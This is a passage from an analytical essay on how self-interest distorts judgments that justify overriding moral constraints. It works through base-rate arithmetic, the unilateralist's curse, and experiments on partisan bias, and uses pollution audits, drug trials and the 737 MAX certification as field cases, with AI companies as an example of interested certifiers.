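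Igor Primoratz also finds Walzer's version too vague. He holds that killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong, and proposes a narrower exception than Walzer's, for "moral disaster". Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* rejects any exception, but takes seriously the criticism that this is unrealistic. It also reports Brian Orend's view that a supreme emergency is a tragedy in which every option involves a severe moral violation.

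In a passage that Mises Daily quotes, Coady argues that allowing war only when the justification is obvious and overwhelming is likely to turn out better than a looser rule, because people can easily misinterpret and abuse a wider range of justifications. Whether he is right depends on how often people who claim a justification actually have one.

### How often a certified emergency is real

Some invented figures show why the frequency matters so much. Suppose that one claimed emergency in 100 is real, and that a disinterested judge certifies 90 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the false ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are real. She certifies 90 of those and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only about 15 percent of the 585 emergencies she certifies are real.

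Suppose an interested judge also recognises 90 percent of the real emergencies, but her interest leads her to certify 30 percent of the false ones. Of the 3,060 emergencies she certifies, 90, or about 3 percent, are real. She still judges most claims correctly, but without other evidence, an outsider who hears her declare an emergency should be nearly sure that there isn't one.

Let *r* be the share of claims that are real, *s* the share of real emergencies that the judge certifies, and *f* the share of false claims that she certifies. The chance that a certified emergency is real is *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*). If half of all claims were real, this chance would be 95 percent for the disinterested judge and 75 percent for the interested one, whose bias would still matter even though most of her certifications would be correct.

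This is a problem for threshold deontologists who answer the charge of abuse by setting the threshold very high. Cook says that they and absolutists would then agree in almost every case. But a higher threshold makes genuine cases rarer, so unless people also make fewer false claims, a larger share of the certified emergencies will be false. People who profit from emergencies can increase that share before the judge hears anything, because they will put forward weaker claims.

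### Several judges, each free to act

Even well-meaning judges with no stake will override a constraint too often if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it if she thinks it would do more good than harm. Their estimates vary, and the step goes ahead even if only the most optimistic person approves. The group therefore acts on its highest estimate, which is usually too high.

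If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If five people each wrongly certify an emergency 10 percent of the time, this chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. To keep the group's chance at 10 percent, each person would have to err only about 2 percent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from the size of people's errors. Each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, which is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person approves the step about 16 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one person in a group of five does is about 58 percent. If self-interest adds half a standard deviation to everyone's estimate, these figures rise to 31 and 84 percent.

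One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples involves fear of a rival. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether his decision did more harm than good. Rotblat had no company to enrich, but he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

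The 41 percent figure depends on people's mistakes being independent. If five companies rely on the same faulty forecast, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one acts falls toward the 10 percent for a single company. Their agreement is then also much weaker evidence for an outsider.

### Discounting, stricter standards and loss of authority

A judge who knows about these problems could discount her own verdict. Careful bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone who could take a step alone should estimate its value on the assumption that she is the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of their model, where harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, each member of a group of two should act only if her estimate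 is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. In a group of four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

Discounting for self-interest is harder, because the judge has to know how biased she is. In the invented example, a yes from the disinterested judge should multiply the odds of a real emergency by 18 (90 percent divided by 5), while a yes from the interested judge should multiply them only by 3. But an interested judge will seldom think her own yes deserves only the smaller multiplier. She can't find out by rechecking her reasoning, since motivated reasoning seems impartial to the person doing it. The track record of other people in her position would be a better guide, if one exists.

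A second response is to hold interested deciders to a stricter standard, which other people can set in advance. If self-interest only makes a judge more willing to say yes, demanding stronger evidence corrects the problem completely. But if it makes her worse at telling real emergencies from false ones, as in the invented example, a stricter standard corrects only part of the problem. In a simple model where the evidence for real and for false emergencies follows two overlapping bell curves, a standard strict enough to bring the share of false emergencies she certifies back down to 5 percent would also make her miss 44 percent of the real ones. About 10 percent of the emergencies she certified would be real, compared with 15 percent for the disinterested judge.

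One could instead require higher stakes for an interested party, for example 10,000 lives where a disinterested person would need 1,000. The interested party can easily evade this requirement if they also estimate the number of lives at stake.

The third response is Locke's, which takes the decision away from the person judging her own emergency. In a version that Bostrom and colleagues describe with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", a person keeps her own opinion about the emergency but lets the group decide what to do. The table compares three rules for five independent judges, each of whom recognises 90 percent of real emergencies.

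| Who can authorise action | Chance of acting in a false emergency, if each judge errs 10% of the time | The same, if each errs 30% of the time | Chance of acting in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one judge | 41% | 83% | over 99% |
| A majority | 1% | 16% | 99% |
| All five together | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 59% |

Majority voting works well here, but it can't remove a bias that all the voters share, and its result depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people can't take a step because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. Polling only those who could act leaves these people out. A vote among the companies building advanced AI, for example, would leave out everyone who had decided not to build it.

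Requiring unanimity has the opposite fault. Any one judge can block action, so the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the UN Security Council. In the table, five judges who must all agree fail to act in 41 percent of real emergencies.

None of these responses requires a different moral threshold for interested people. If the emergency is real, overriding the constraint may be right no matter who does it. But a person's interest in the outcome affects whether she should act on her own belief that the emergency is real.

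### Objections

Showing that someone profits from a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A drug company's chemist may be right that the company's drug works, and the directors in the opening example may be right about their rival. An outsider should check their evidence if he can, and should accept a good argument whoever makes it. Their interest matters to the extent that he has to take their word, which is a great deal when the evidence is confidential or depends on expert judgment. Because interested people choose which evidence to present, he should also look for what they have left out, not just for errors in what they have shown him.

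A more difficult objection is that deferring to others could be disastrous if the emergency is real. In the invented example, the interested judge certifies 33 false emergencies for every real one. Overriding the constraint every time would still do more good than harm if averting a real emergency did over 33 times as much good as a needless override did harm. Many catastrophes would easily meet that condition. If each override killed one person and each real emergency would otherwise kill a million, acting on all 3,060 certifications would kill 3,060 people and save 90 million. Someone who judges by expected results could reasonably accept that.

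But the judge also supplied the figure of a million. If outsiders always discount her claims by the same factor, she can overcome the discount by describing a bigger catastrophe, and a claim that humanity will go extinct will overcome almost any factor. Disasters that kill a million people are also much rarer than disasters that kill ten, so the share of claims that are real is unlikely to be one in 100 at every size. An outsider should therefore start out more doubtful as the claimed stakes rise, and should want someone else's estimate of their size. When there is no time to get one, a person may have to act on her own judgment and answer for it afterwards, much as Shue and Quiggin proposed for torturers.

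History offers some support for people who refuse to defer. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that more conformity would have made history go better. But they reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers published. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its case on their concession. Ellsberg differs from the directors in the opening example in that he was exposing other people's conduct and stood to gain no money from it.

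Those who deny an emergency have interests too. A rival company may want a competitor to stop, and a regulator may want a larger budget. It would be unfair to discount only the side one dislikes, which is roughly what Coady accuses Walzer of doing with states and insurgents. An outsider who discounts both sides is left with the evidence that neither controls and what he knows about how often such claims prove true, not with the company's own estimate. He can also give extra weight to statements that go against a speaker's interest. If a company would profit from declaring an emergency, its denial of one is usually better evidence than its declaration.

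Finally, every available judge will have some stake in the answer. Magistrates have careers, and members of the public may own shares in the company or fear for their jobs. This doesn't justify letting the most interested party decide, since the same reasoning would let defendants judge their own trials. Even among imperfect judges, the choice matters. If one judge wrongly certifies 5 percent of false emergencies and another wrongly certifies 30 percent, the emergencies the first certifies are five times as likely to be real.

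An independent judge may know less, because the people who understand a dangerous technology best often work for the companies that sell it. Suppose an outside judge wrongly certifies only 5 percent of false emergencies but, for lack of expertise, recognises only half of the real ones. About 9 percent of the emergencies she certifies would be real, three times the figure for the interested expert, but she would miss 50 of the 100 real emergencies, while the expert missed ten. Which of them should decide depends on how much worse it is to miss a real emergency than to act on a false one, and on how much self-interest distorts an expert's judgment.

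## Laboratory experiments on judgment under self-interest

To decide how far to discount an interested party's judgment, an outsider needs to know how much the interest distorts it. This is hard to measure in ordinary life because lawyers choose their clients and executives choose their companies, so their opinions may have led them to their positions. In an experiment, researchers can assign the interest at random. If people on opposite sides then interpret the same evidence differently, their earlier beliefs can't be the reason.

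### One case file, two sides

In the best-known experiments of this kind, participants played the two sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. The researchers gave both sides the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas case and told them that a judge had read it and set an award. Each participant guessed the award and said what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the judge's actual award, $30,560, earned a $1 bonus. The two sides then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes.

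An early version of the experiment, in 1993, used 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the plaintiffs' guesses of the award averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', a gap nearly half the size of the actual award. The two sides' views of a fair settlement differed by $17,709. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour, and pairs who disagreed more about the award were less likely to settle.

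That last result may only reflect stubbornness, since stubborn people might both make extreme guesses and bargain hard. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested this by changing when participants learned their roles. Some learned which side they would bargain for before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made both estimates. When participants knew their roles from the start, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned them afterwards.

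Everyone in the experiment bargained as a plaintiff or a defendant, with the same money at stake and the same reasons to bluff. If the disagreements had come from strategic talk, when people learned their roles would have made no difference. The group that learned them early differed only in having read the evidence as partisans. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, gives the hypothesis behind the design, that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have made. A certifier might therefore judge better if she wrote down her estimate before she knew which answer would pay, though company directors nearly always know that already.

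The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles beforehand, and how people weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the difference. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, which seems generous. The original fall from 28 to 6 percent is not a good estimate of the effect of knowing one's role early.

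Stark and Milyavsky used the same accident with 468 students at twelve American law schools, who each acted as a lawyer for one side. They raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation. Among students given no help correcting their bias, those acting for the plaintiff predicted awards $8,172 higher than those acting for the defendant did, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The two sides' views of a fair settlement differed by $16,351, too much to plausibly be due to chance. The bias in forecasting was considerably smaller than in the earlier studies, while the bias about fairness was about as large as in 1993.

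This distinction matters for override thresholds because a certifier has to make two judgments. She has to forecast how much harm is coming, and wishful thinking may distort that forecast only modestly. She also has to decide whether that much harm justifies breaking a constraint, which is more like the fairness question.

Bias can appear quickly. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students act out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading in groups of three: a lawyer for the government, a lawyer for the defendant and a justice. Most of them had learned their roles less than 40 minutes before they predicted the outcome. Half of the government's lawyers expected the government to win, compared with a fifth of the defendant's lawyers and 40 percent of the justices. Spamann notes that a gap of 30 percentage points is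 consistent with 70 percent of the students being unbiased. An outsider can't tell from an average effect of this kind whether a particular judge is biased.

### Taking a side without profiting from it

The students in Spamann's classroom gained nothing from a government victory, and they had stopped acting as anyone's lawyer by the time they made their predictions. Spamann therefore uses the neutral term "role-induced bias" rather than "motivated reasoning". In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) had people act as prosecutors or defence counsel, then give up the role and predict the court's ruling. The bias remained despite a reward for accuracy, which Stark and Milyavsky put at 100 euros. Engel and Glockner think that people who argue for a conclusion adjust their view of the evidence until it forms a coherent story, mainly by playing down what doesn't fit, and that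 they keep believing the story after they no longer have a reason to argue for it.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tried to separate the effect of money from the effect of taking a side. They first gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five invented cases in which a company's accounts stretched the rules. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. When the auditors had to put their own figures on the accounts, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

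The effect of eight percentage points is small, but it came from a single line in the instructions about an imaginary client. These auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The auditors gave only one set of answers, so their part of the study can't show whether they privately believed those answers. To test private belief, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients openly, then gave the experimenter a private valuation. They knew he would compare it with a figure from impartial experts, and they earned $3 if they came within $3 million of that figure. The experts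 had valued the company at $14 million. In private, sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the prospect of future business from the client. The method of payment had no significant effect on the private valuations, but with only 56 agents spread over three kinds of pay and two sides, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Agents on fixed fees were biased too, which shows that people can become biased without a financial reason. Moore and colleagues suggest that someone paid to take a position can tell herself she did it for the money, while someone without that explanation may resolve the awkwardness by coming to believe what she said. If they are right, an unpaid advocate could be a worse judge than a paid one.

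The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their valuations were about $130,000 too low, but they were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a further experiment, researchers gave 112 new participants fixed pay and varied whether agents got to know their clients, only sat beside them or never met them. Again, valuations depended on which side the agents represented, and the closeness of the relationship made no significant difference. Of these agents, 57 percent bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25 percent were right.

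A safety officer who has spent years arguing her company's case might give a biased answer even if the company pays her a fixed salary and no shares.

### Telling people about the conflict

If interested parties can't correct their own bias, their listeners might be able to adjust for it once they know about the interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with a jar of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). One participant saw the jar from a distance and estimated its value with advice from another who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told some of their estimators about this incentive.

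Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Disclosure made the estimators more suspicious, but they took off only about $2 more, less than the roughly $4 the advisers had added. As a result, the estimators made worse estimates when the interest was disclosed than when it was secret, although disclosure was supposed to protect them.

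Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects her listener to discount what she says may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that a listener who has been fairly warned has only himself to blame.

The same three researchers found harmful effects of disclosure again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but other researchers have not always found them. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters stated their result in the title of a 2013 article, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found a benefit in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), where advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Many declined the conflict when they would have had to disclose it, and their advice improved. A company that has already built its business around a technology can't easily make that choice, so the experiments with unavoidable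 conflicts are the better guide to its case. They give no reason to expect that honestly disclosing its interests will make its claims more reliable.

### Convenient beliefs about other people

The directors in the opening example have an interest in thinking badly of their rival. Rafael Di Tella and three colleagues studied this kind of convenient suspicion in *Conveniently Upset* (2015). Participants earned tokens in pairs. One partner could then take some of the other's tokens, while the other could accept a side payment for selling the tokens at a low price, a corrupt deal that left less money for the pair to share. The researchers let some takers seize up to eight of their partner's ten tokens and others no more than two. Those who could take more did so, and they also thought their partner more likely to accept the corrupt deal, although the partners were no different. The researchers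 concluded that people persuade themselves that others are selfish so that they can act selfishly.

Nadja Ging-Jehli, Florian Schneider and Roberto Weber disputed this in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (2020). They designed a game even closer to the directors' situation, in which a player could take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from doing harm later. They paid both the players and neutral observers for accurate beliefs about the opponent, and the two groups' beliefs did not differ. They then repeated Di Tella's experiment with neutral observers added. As Di Tella had found, people with more to gain from suspicion viewed others less favourably than people with less to gain, but they were no more negative than the observers.

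The difference Di Tella found is probably real, but it may have arisen because the people who could take only two tokens were too charitable to their partners, rather than because those who could take eight were unfair. This is the best experimental evidence in favour of an interested party who warns about a rival. However, it comes from simple games whose rules everyone knew, and a competitor's intentions are much harder to read than an opponent's options in a game.

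Other experiments concern the replacement argument directly. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered people money to agree to the killing of a laboratory mouse. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member agreed. Significantly more people chose the money in groups than alone, and the pattern was the same when the choice concerned a charity instead of mice. People's beliefs about whether their own decision would matter explained much of the difference.

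Those beliefs could be reasonable. If each of the other seven members agrees with probability *q*, one person's refusal saves the mice with probability (1 − *q*)^7. At *q* = 0.5 that is 1 in 128, so a participant who says the mice will die anyway is nearly always right, and eight people reasoning this way will nearly always kill eight mice. The experiment shows how much harm a group can do when each member uses a true replacement argument, but it does not show that people invent false ones.

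In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether people act more selfishly when someone else could take the selfish option if they declined it. People did so when no social norm classed the act as immoral, but the possible replacement made no difference when such a norm existed. Which result fits a company building a risky technology depends on whether the norm against endangering others applies to it. Many people would say it does, but the company may see itself as a protector, to whom the norm does not apply.

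### Political identity and arithmetic

Researchers can't randomly assign an ideological interest as easily as a side in a lawsuit, because people arrive with their commitments. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic instead used existing political loyalties. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results that was easy to misread, because the largest number suggested the wrong answer and finding the right one required comparing proportions. Some participants read that the figures came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that the same figures compared crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

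People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate did. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning skills to defend their side. If this were generally true, expertise would make the problem worse in any plan to have experts with strong convictions certify emergencies.

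The evidence for that conclusion has weakened. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested it in a large probability sample of Americans and reported the result in the title of their 2023 article, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. Skilled people may be as biased as others, but it is doubtful that their skill makes them more biased.

Even the bias is harder to interpret here than in the courtroom experiments, because of the observational equivalence that Hutmacher and colleagues describe. A liberal who doubts a table showing that a gun ban raised crime may be defending her identity or relying on other studies she has read. The main way to separate these explanations is to assign roles at random. Such experiments show that a new allegiance can bias people within an hour, but they don't measure the effect of twenty years of devotion to a cause.

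Stark and Milyavsky found one trait that predicted who would be biased. Students with a higher need for closure, meaning a preference for a definite answer over an ambiguous one, favoured their own side more. An organisation choosing a certifier might look for someone who is comfortable saying she doesn't know.

### What reduces the bias

In these experiments, warning people about the bias did very little to reduce it. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes earlier work in which the three researchers told people about the bias before they bargained. The warning changed neither their estimates nor how often they settled. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Spamann showed some of his students a reminder that he wanted their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was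 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it. This difference was not clear evidence that the reminder helped, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect.

Asking negotiators to write down the weaknesses in their own case before estimating the award worked much better. Babcock and colleagues tested this using the motorcycle case with 98 business students, whose negotiation results counted toward their grades. Among pairs who were not asked to do this, 35 percent failed to settle, and the plaintiffs' estimates were $21,783 higher than the defendants'. Among pairs who did the exercise, 4 percent failed to settle, and the gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from chance.

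Part of that success may have come from a hint in the original instructions, which Stark and Milyavsky obtained. The instructions also told students that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', so anyone who believed this knew roughly how far to adjust their answer. Stark and Milyavsky cut a sentence they considered too suggestive and tried the exercise on half of their law students. It removed the gap in predictions of the award, but the gap in judgments of fairness was still $15,684, about the same as without the exercise, even though students could list four or five sensible weaknesses in their client's case.

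Stark and Milyavsky also report that the exercise failed when other researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases. Those researchers suspected that the lawyers had too much invested in the outcome. This is good reason to doubt that the remedy would work on a company's executives, who have far more invested than a student does.

Reviews of this literature differ on whether the bias can be corrected. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) says that researchers can reduce impasse by correcting bargainers' biases, while *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) reads some of the same team's work as suggesting that the bias generally survives both experience and attempts to remove it. Much of the disagreement disappears when warnings about the bias are separated from exercises that make people produce the opposing evidence themselves.

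Breaking a judgment into parts may also help. Spamann describes an experiment by Mark Schweizer, who had participants estimate each input to a probability calculation separately and then showed them the result. This eliminated the bias, though the participants were not lawyers and the question was not a legal one. A certifier could do the same with the size of a catastrophe, its likelihood, and the chance that breaking a constraint would prevent it. The method would help her only if she did not know which estimates would produce the result she wanted.

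### How far the results carry

None of these experiments measures how far an interested judge is from the truth, so they don't show what share of false emergencies such a judge would certify. Spamann points out that when two randomly assigned groups disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the difference alone can't show which. The auditors' cases had no agreed answer, so nobody can say how many of the approvals were mistakes.

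The rewards for accuracy were small, either a $1 bonus or a few dollars, which gave people little reason to think hard. Someone deciding about many lives might try much harder to be right. But larger sums do not seem to solve the problem. It persisted when Engel and Glockner offered 100 euros, and it apparently persists in real litigation. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of 2,000 civil trials in California in which 61 percent of plaintiffs and 24 percent of defendants did worse at trial than they would have by accepting the other side's last offer. Those figures exaggerate the error, because the sample leaves out everyone who settled and because a reasonable gamble can still lose. But defendants who misjudged a case lost $1.1 million on average, so the parties had good reason to be careful.

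Most of the participants were students, but the evidence that experienced people do better is weak. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people whose roles matched their own extensive experience were too optimistic about the likely result. The Big Four auditors, who averaged five years' experience, also favored their client, and those with more experience did so no less.

Participants usually made their judgments alone, whereas companies decide through committees, with lawyers, engineers and a board. These experiments did not test how committees affect bias. Voting can't remove a bias that all the members share, and deciding as a group may only make them more confident.

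The experiments differ from a real catastrophe declaration most in their subject matter. A judge's award for a motorcycle accident is a familiar kind of fact, and participants could imagine finding out the answer. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on the scale that companies describe, so a certifier has few past cases to check her judgment against. The motorcycle experiment deliberately used an ambiguous case file in the expectation that it would produce more bias, and Dunning and colleagues found a similar effect with ambiguous traits. The bias may therefore be larger for a catastrophe. Fear of being wrong might reduce it, but no experiment has tested this.

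## Field studies of certifiers paid by those they certify

In the experiments, participants who misjudged the evidence lost a small bonus and harmed nobody. Professional certifiers can lose their licences over a false report, and can cause other people's deaths. These risks might make them more careful, but they depend on clients who can take their business elsewhere next year.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

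In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the net effect of these pressures in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required its most polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

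The rules barred any firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, required auditors to renew their certification every two years, and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and inventing the results, which let them undercut honest competitors. A reputation for leniency also attracted customers.

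The researchers worked with the regulator to test a reformed system on factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Of the 473 factories that needed a private audit, they randomly chose 233 for the reformed system and left 240 under the old one. They assigned each factory in the reformed system a random auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The fee covered the cost of the work and did not depend on what the report showed. Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as judged by the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

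Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise re-checks at factories under the old system. The legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell between 75 and 100 percent of that limit, compared with only 19 percent of the re-checks. The auditors reported 7 percent of factories over the limit, while the re-checks found 59 percent over it.

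A result just under the limit is convenient because it passes without looking suspiciously good. The re-checks did not cluster there. They would have if the clustering had an innocent explanation, such as factories cleaning up just enough to pass or the regulator setting the limit at a level most of them already met.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants. Some false reporting continued, since 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the re-checks. Even so, a clean report became much more informative. Under the old system, 56 percent of re-checked readings were within the limit, but auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often. A regulator who read that a measurement was within the limit could therefore be at most 66 percent sure that it was, compared with 56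 percent without the report. Under the reformed system, she could be up to 92 percent sure.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported differently depending on which system a factory belonged to, so the improvement did not come from better auditors.

Factories under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of the other factories. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen dirty water uses up, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191, and the legal limit is 30. The estimate depends a good deal on a few very dirty factories, and capping the top one percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

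Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where the excess was small. More honest reports reduced pollution mainly where a factory could expect the regulator to act on them.

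### Fraud and sincere bias

Much of the misreporting in Gujarat was fraud. An auditor who never took a reading knew he had made up the number, so the trial is weak evidence about motivated reasoning. The fraud probably helps explain why the distortion was so much larger than among the American auditors whom Moore and colleagues tested.

Re-checks catch sincere errors as well as lies because they compare one measurement with another. The threat of being struck off deters only auditors who know they are cheating. The bonus for accuracy gives sincere auditors a reason to look harder, but in laboratory experiments rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias.

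Credit ratings involve more judgment than pollution readings, and they show a similar pattern. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them. Neither study assigned these interests at random, but a rating agency can't easily make up a number without doing any analysis, so sincere bias may explain more of the difference than it does in pollution readings.

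### Company-funded drug trials

Companies also fund many trials of their own medicines. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 update of a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

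Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the difference. The two groups of studies were about equally good at randomising patients and keeping track of them, and the company-funded studies were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that the standard checklists for judging a study's quality do not detect an industry bias that exists.

The comparison can't fully separate bias from honest selection. A company might pay for a large trial only when it already has good reason to think the drug works, so its trials would succeed more often even if everyone were impartial. It might also compare its drug with a weak rival. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other routes to favourable findings that the reviewers named, including how sponsors frame the question, analyse the data, choose which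 results to publish and word the conclusions. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told the outlet that the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias. Her claim is stronger than the review's own grades for the quality of the evidence, which were moderate for results and low for conclusions.

In company-funded studies, the conclusions matched the study's own results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies. This is harder to attribute to selection, because picking a promising drug might produce good results but would not make researchers describe those results inaccurately. Only six papers covered this point, so it is far from settled, but it suggests that interest affects the last step of a study, when someone has to interpret the results. A certifier has to take a similar step when deciding whether a danger is serious enough to cross a threshold.

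### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but lets manufacturers do part of the work. AirInsight, an aviation news site, explains that some Boeing employees are "authorized representatives", who check on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs meet the agency's requirements. Boeing pays these employees' salaries, although they act with the FAA's authority.

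The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a new flight control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

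The committee found several kinds of failure, and self-interest explains some better than others. Engineers assumed that pilots would respond quickly if MCAS malfunctioned, which may have been an honest mistake. The project's chief engineer approved the system without fully understanding it, which looks more like incompetence.

Boeing's handling of a simulator test is harder to excuse. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS malfunction, a condition he described as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, and the rules did not require it to.

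The committee also documented cases in which authorized representatives failed to pass on important safety information. Business Jet Traveler reports that one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not take them to the FAA, and that the company did not change the design adequately. The representative might well have not gone to the FAA because Boeing paid their salary, but they might also have thought that telling colleagues was enough.

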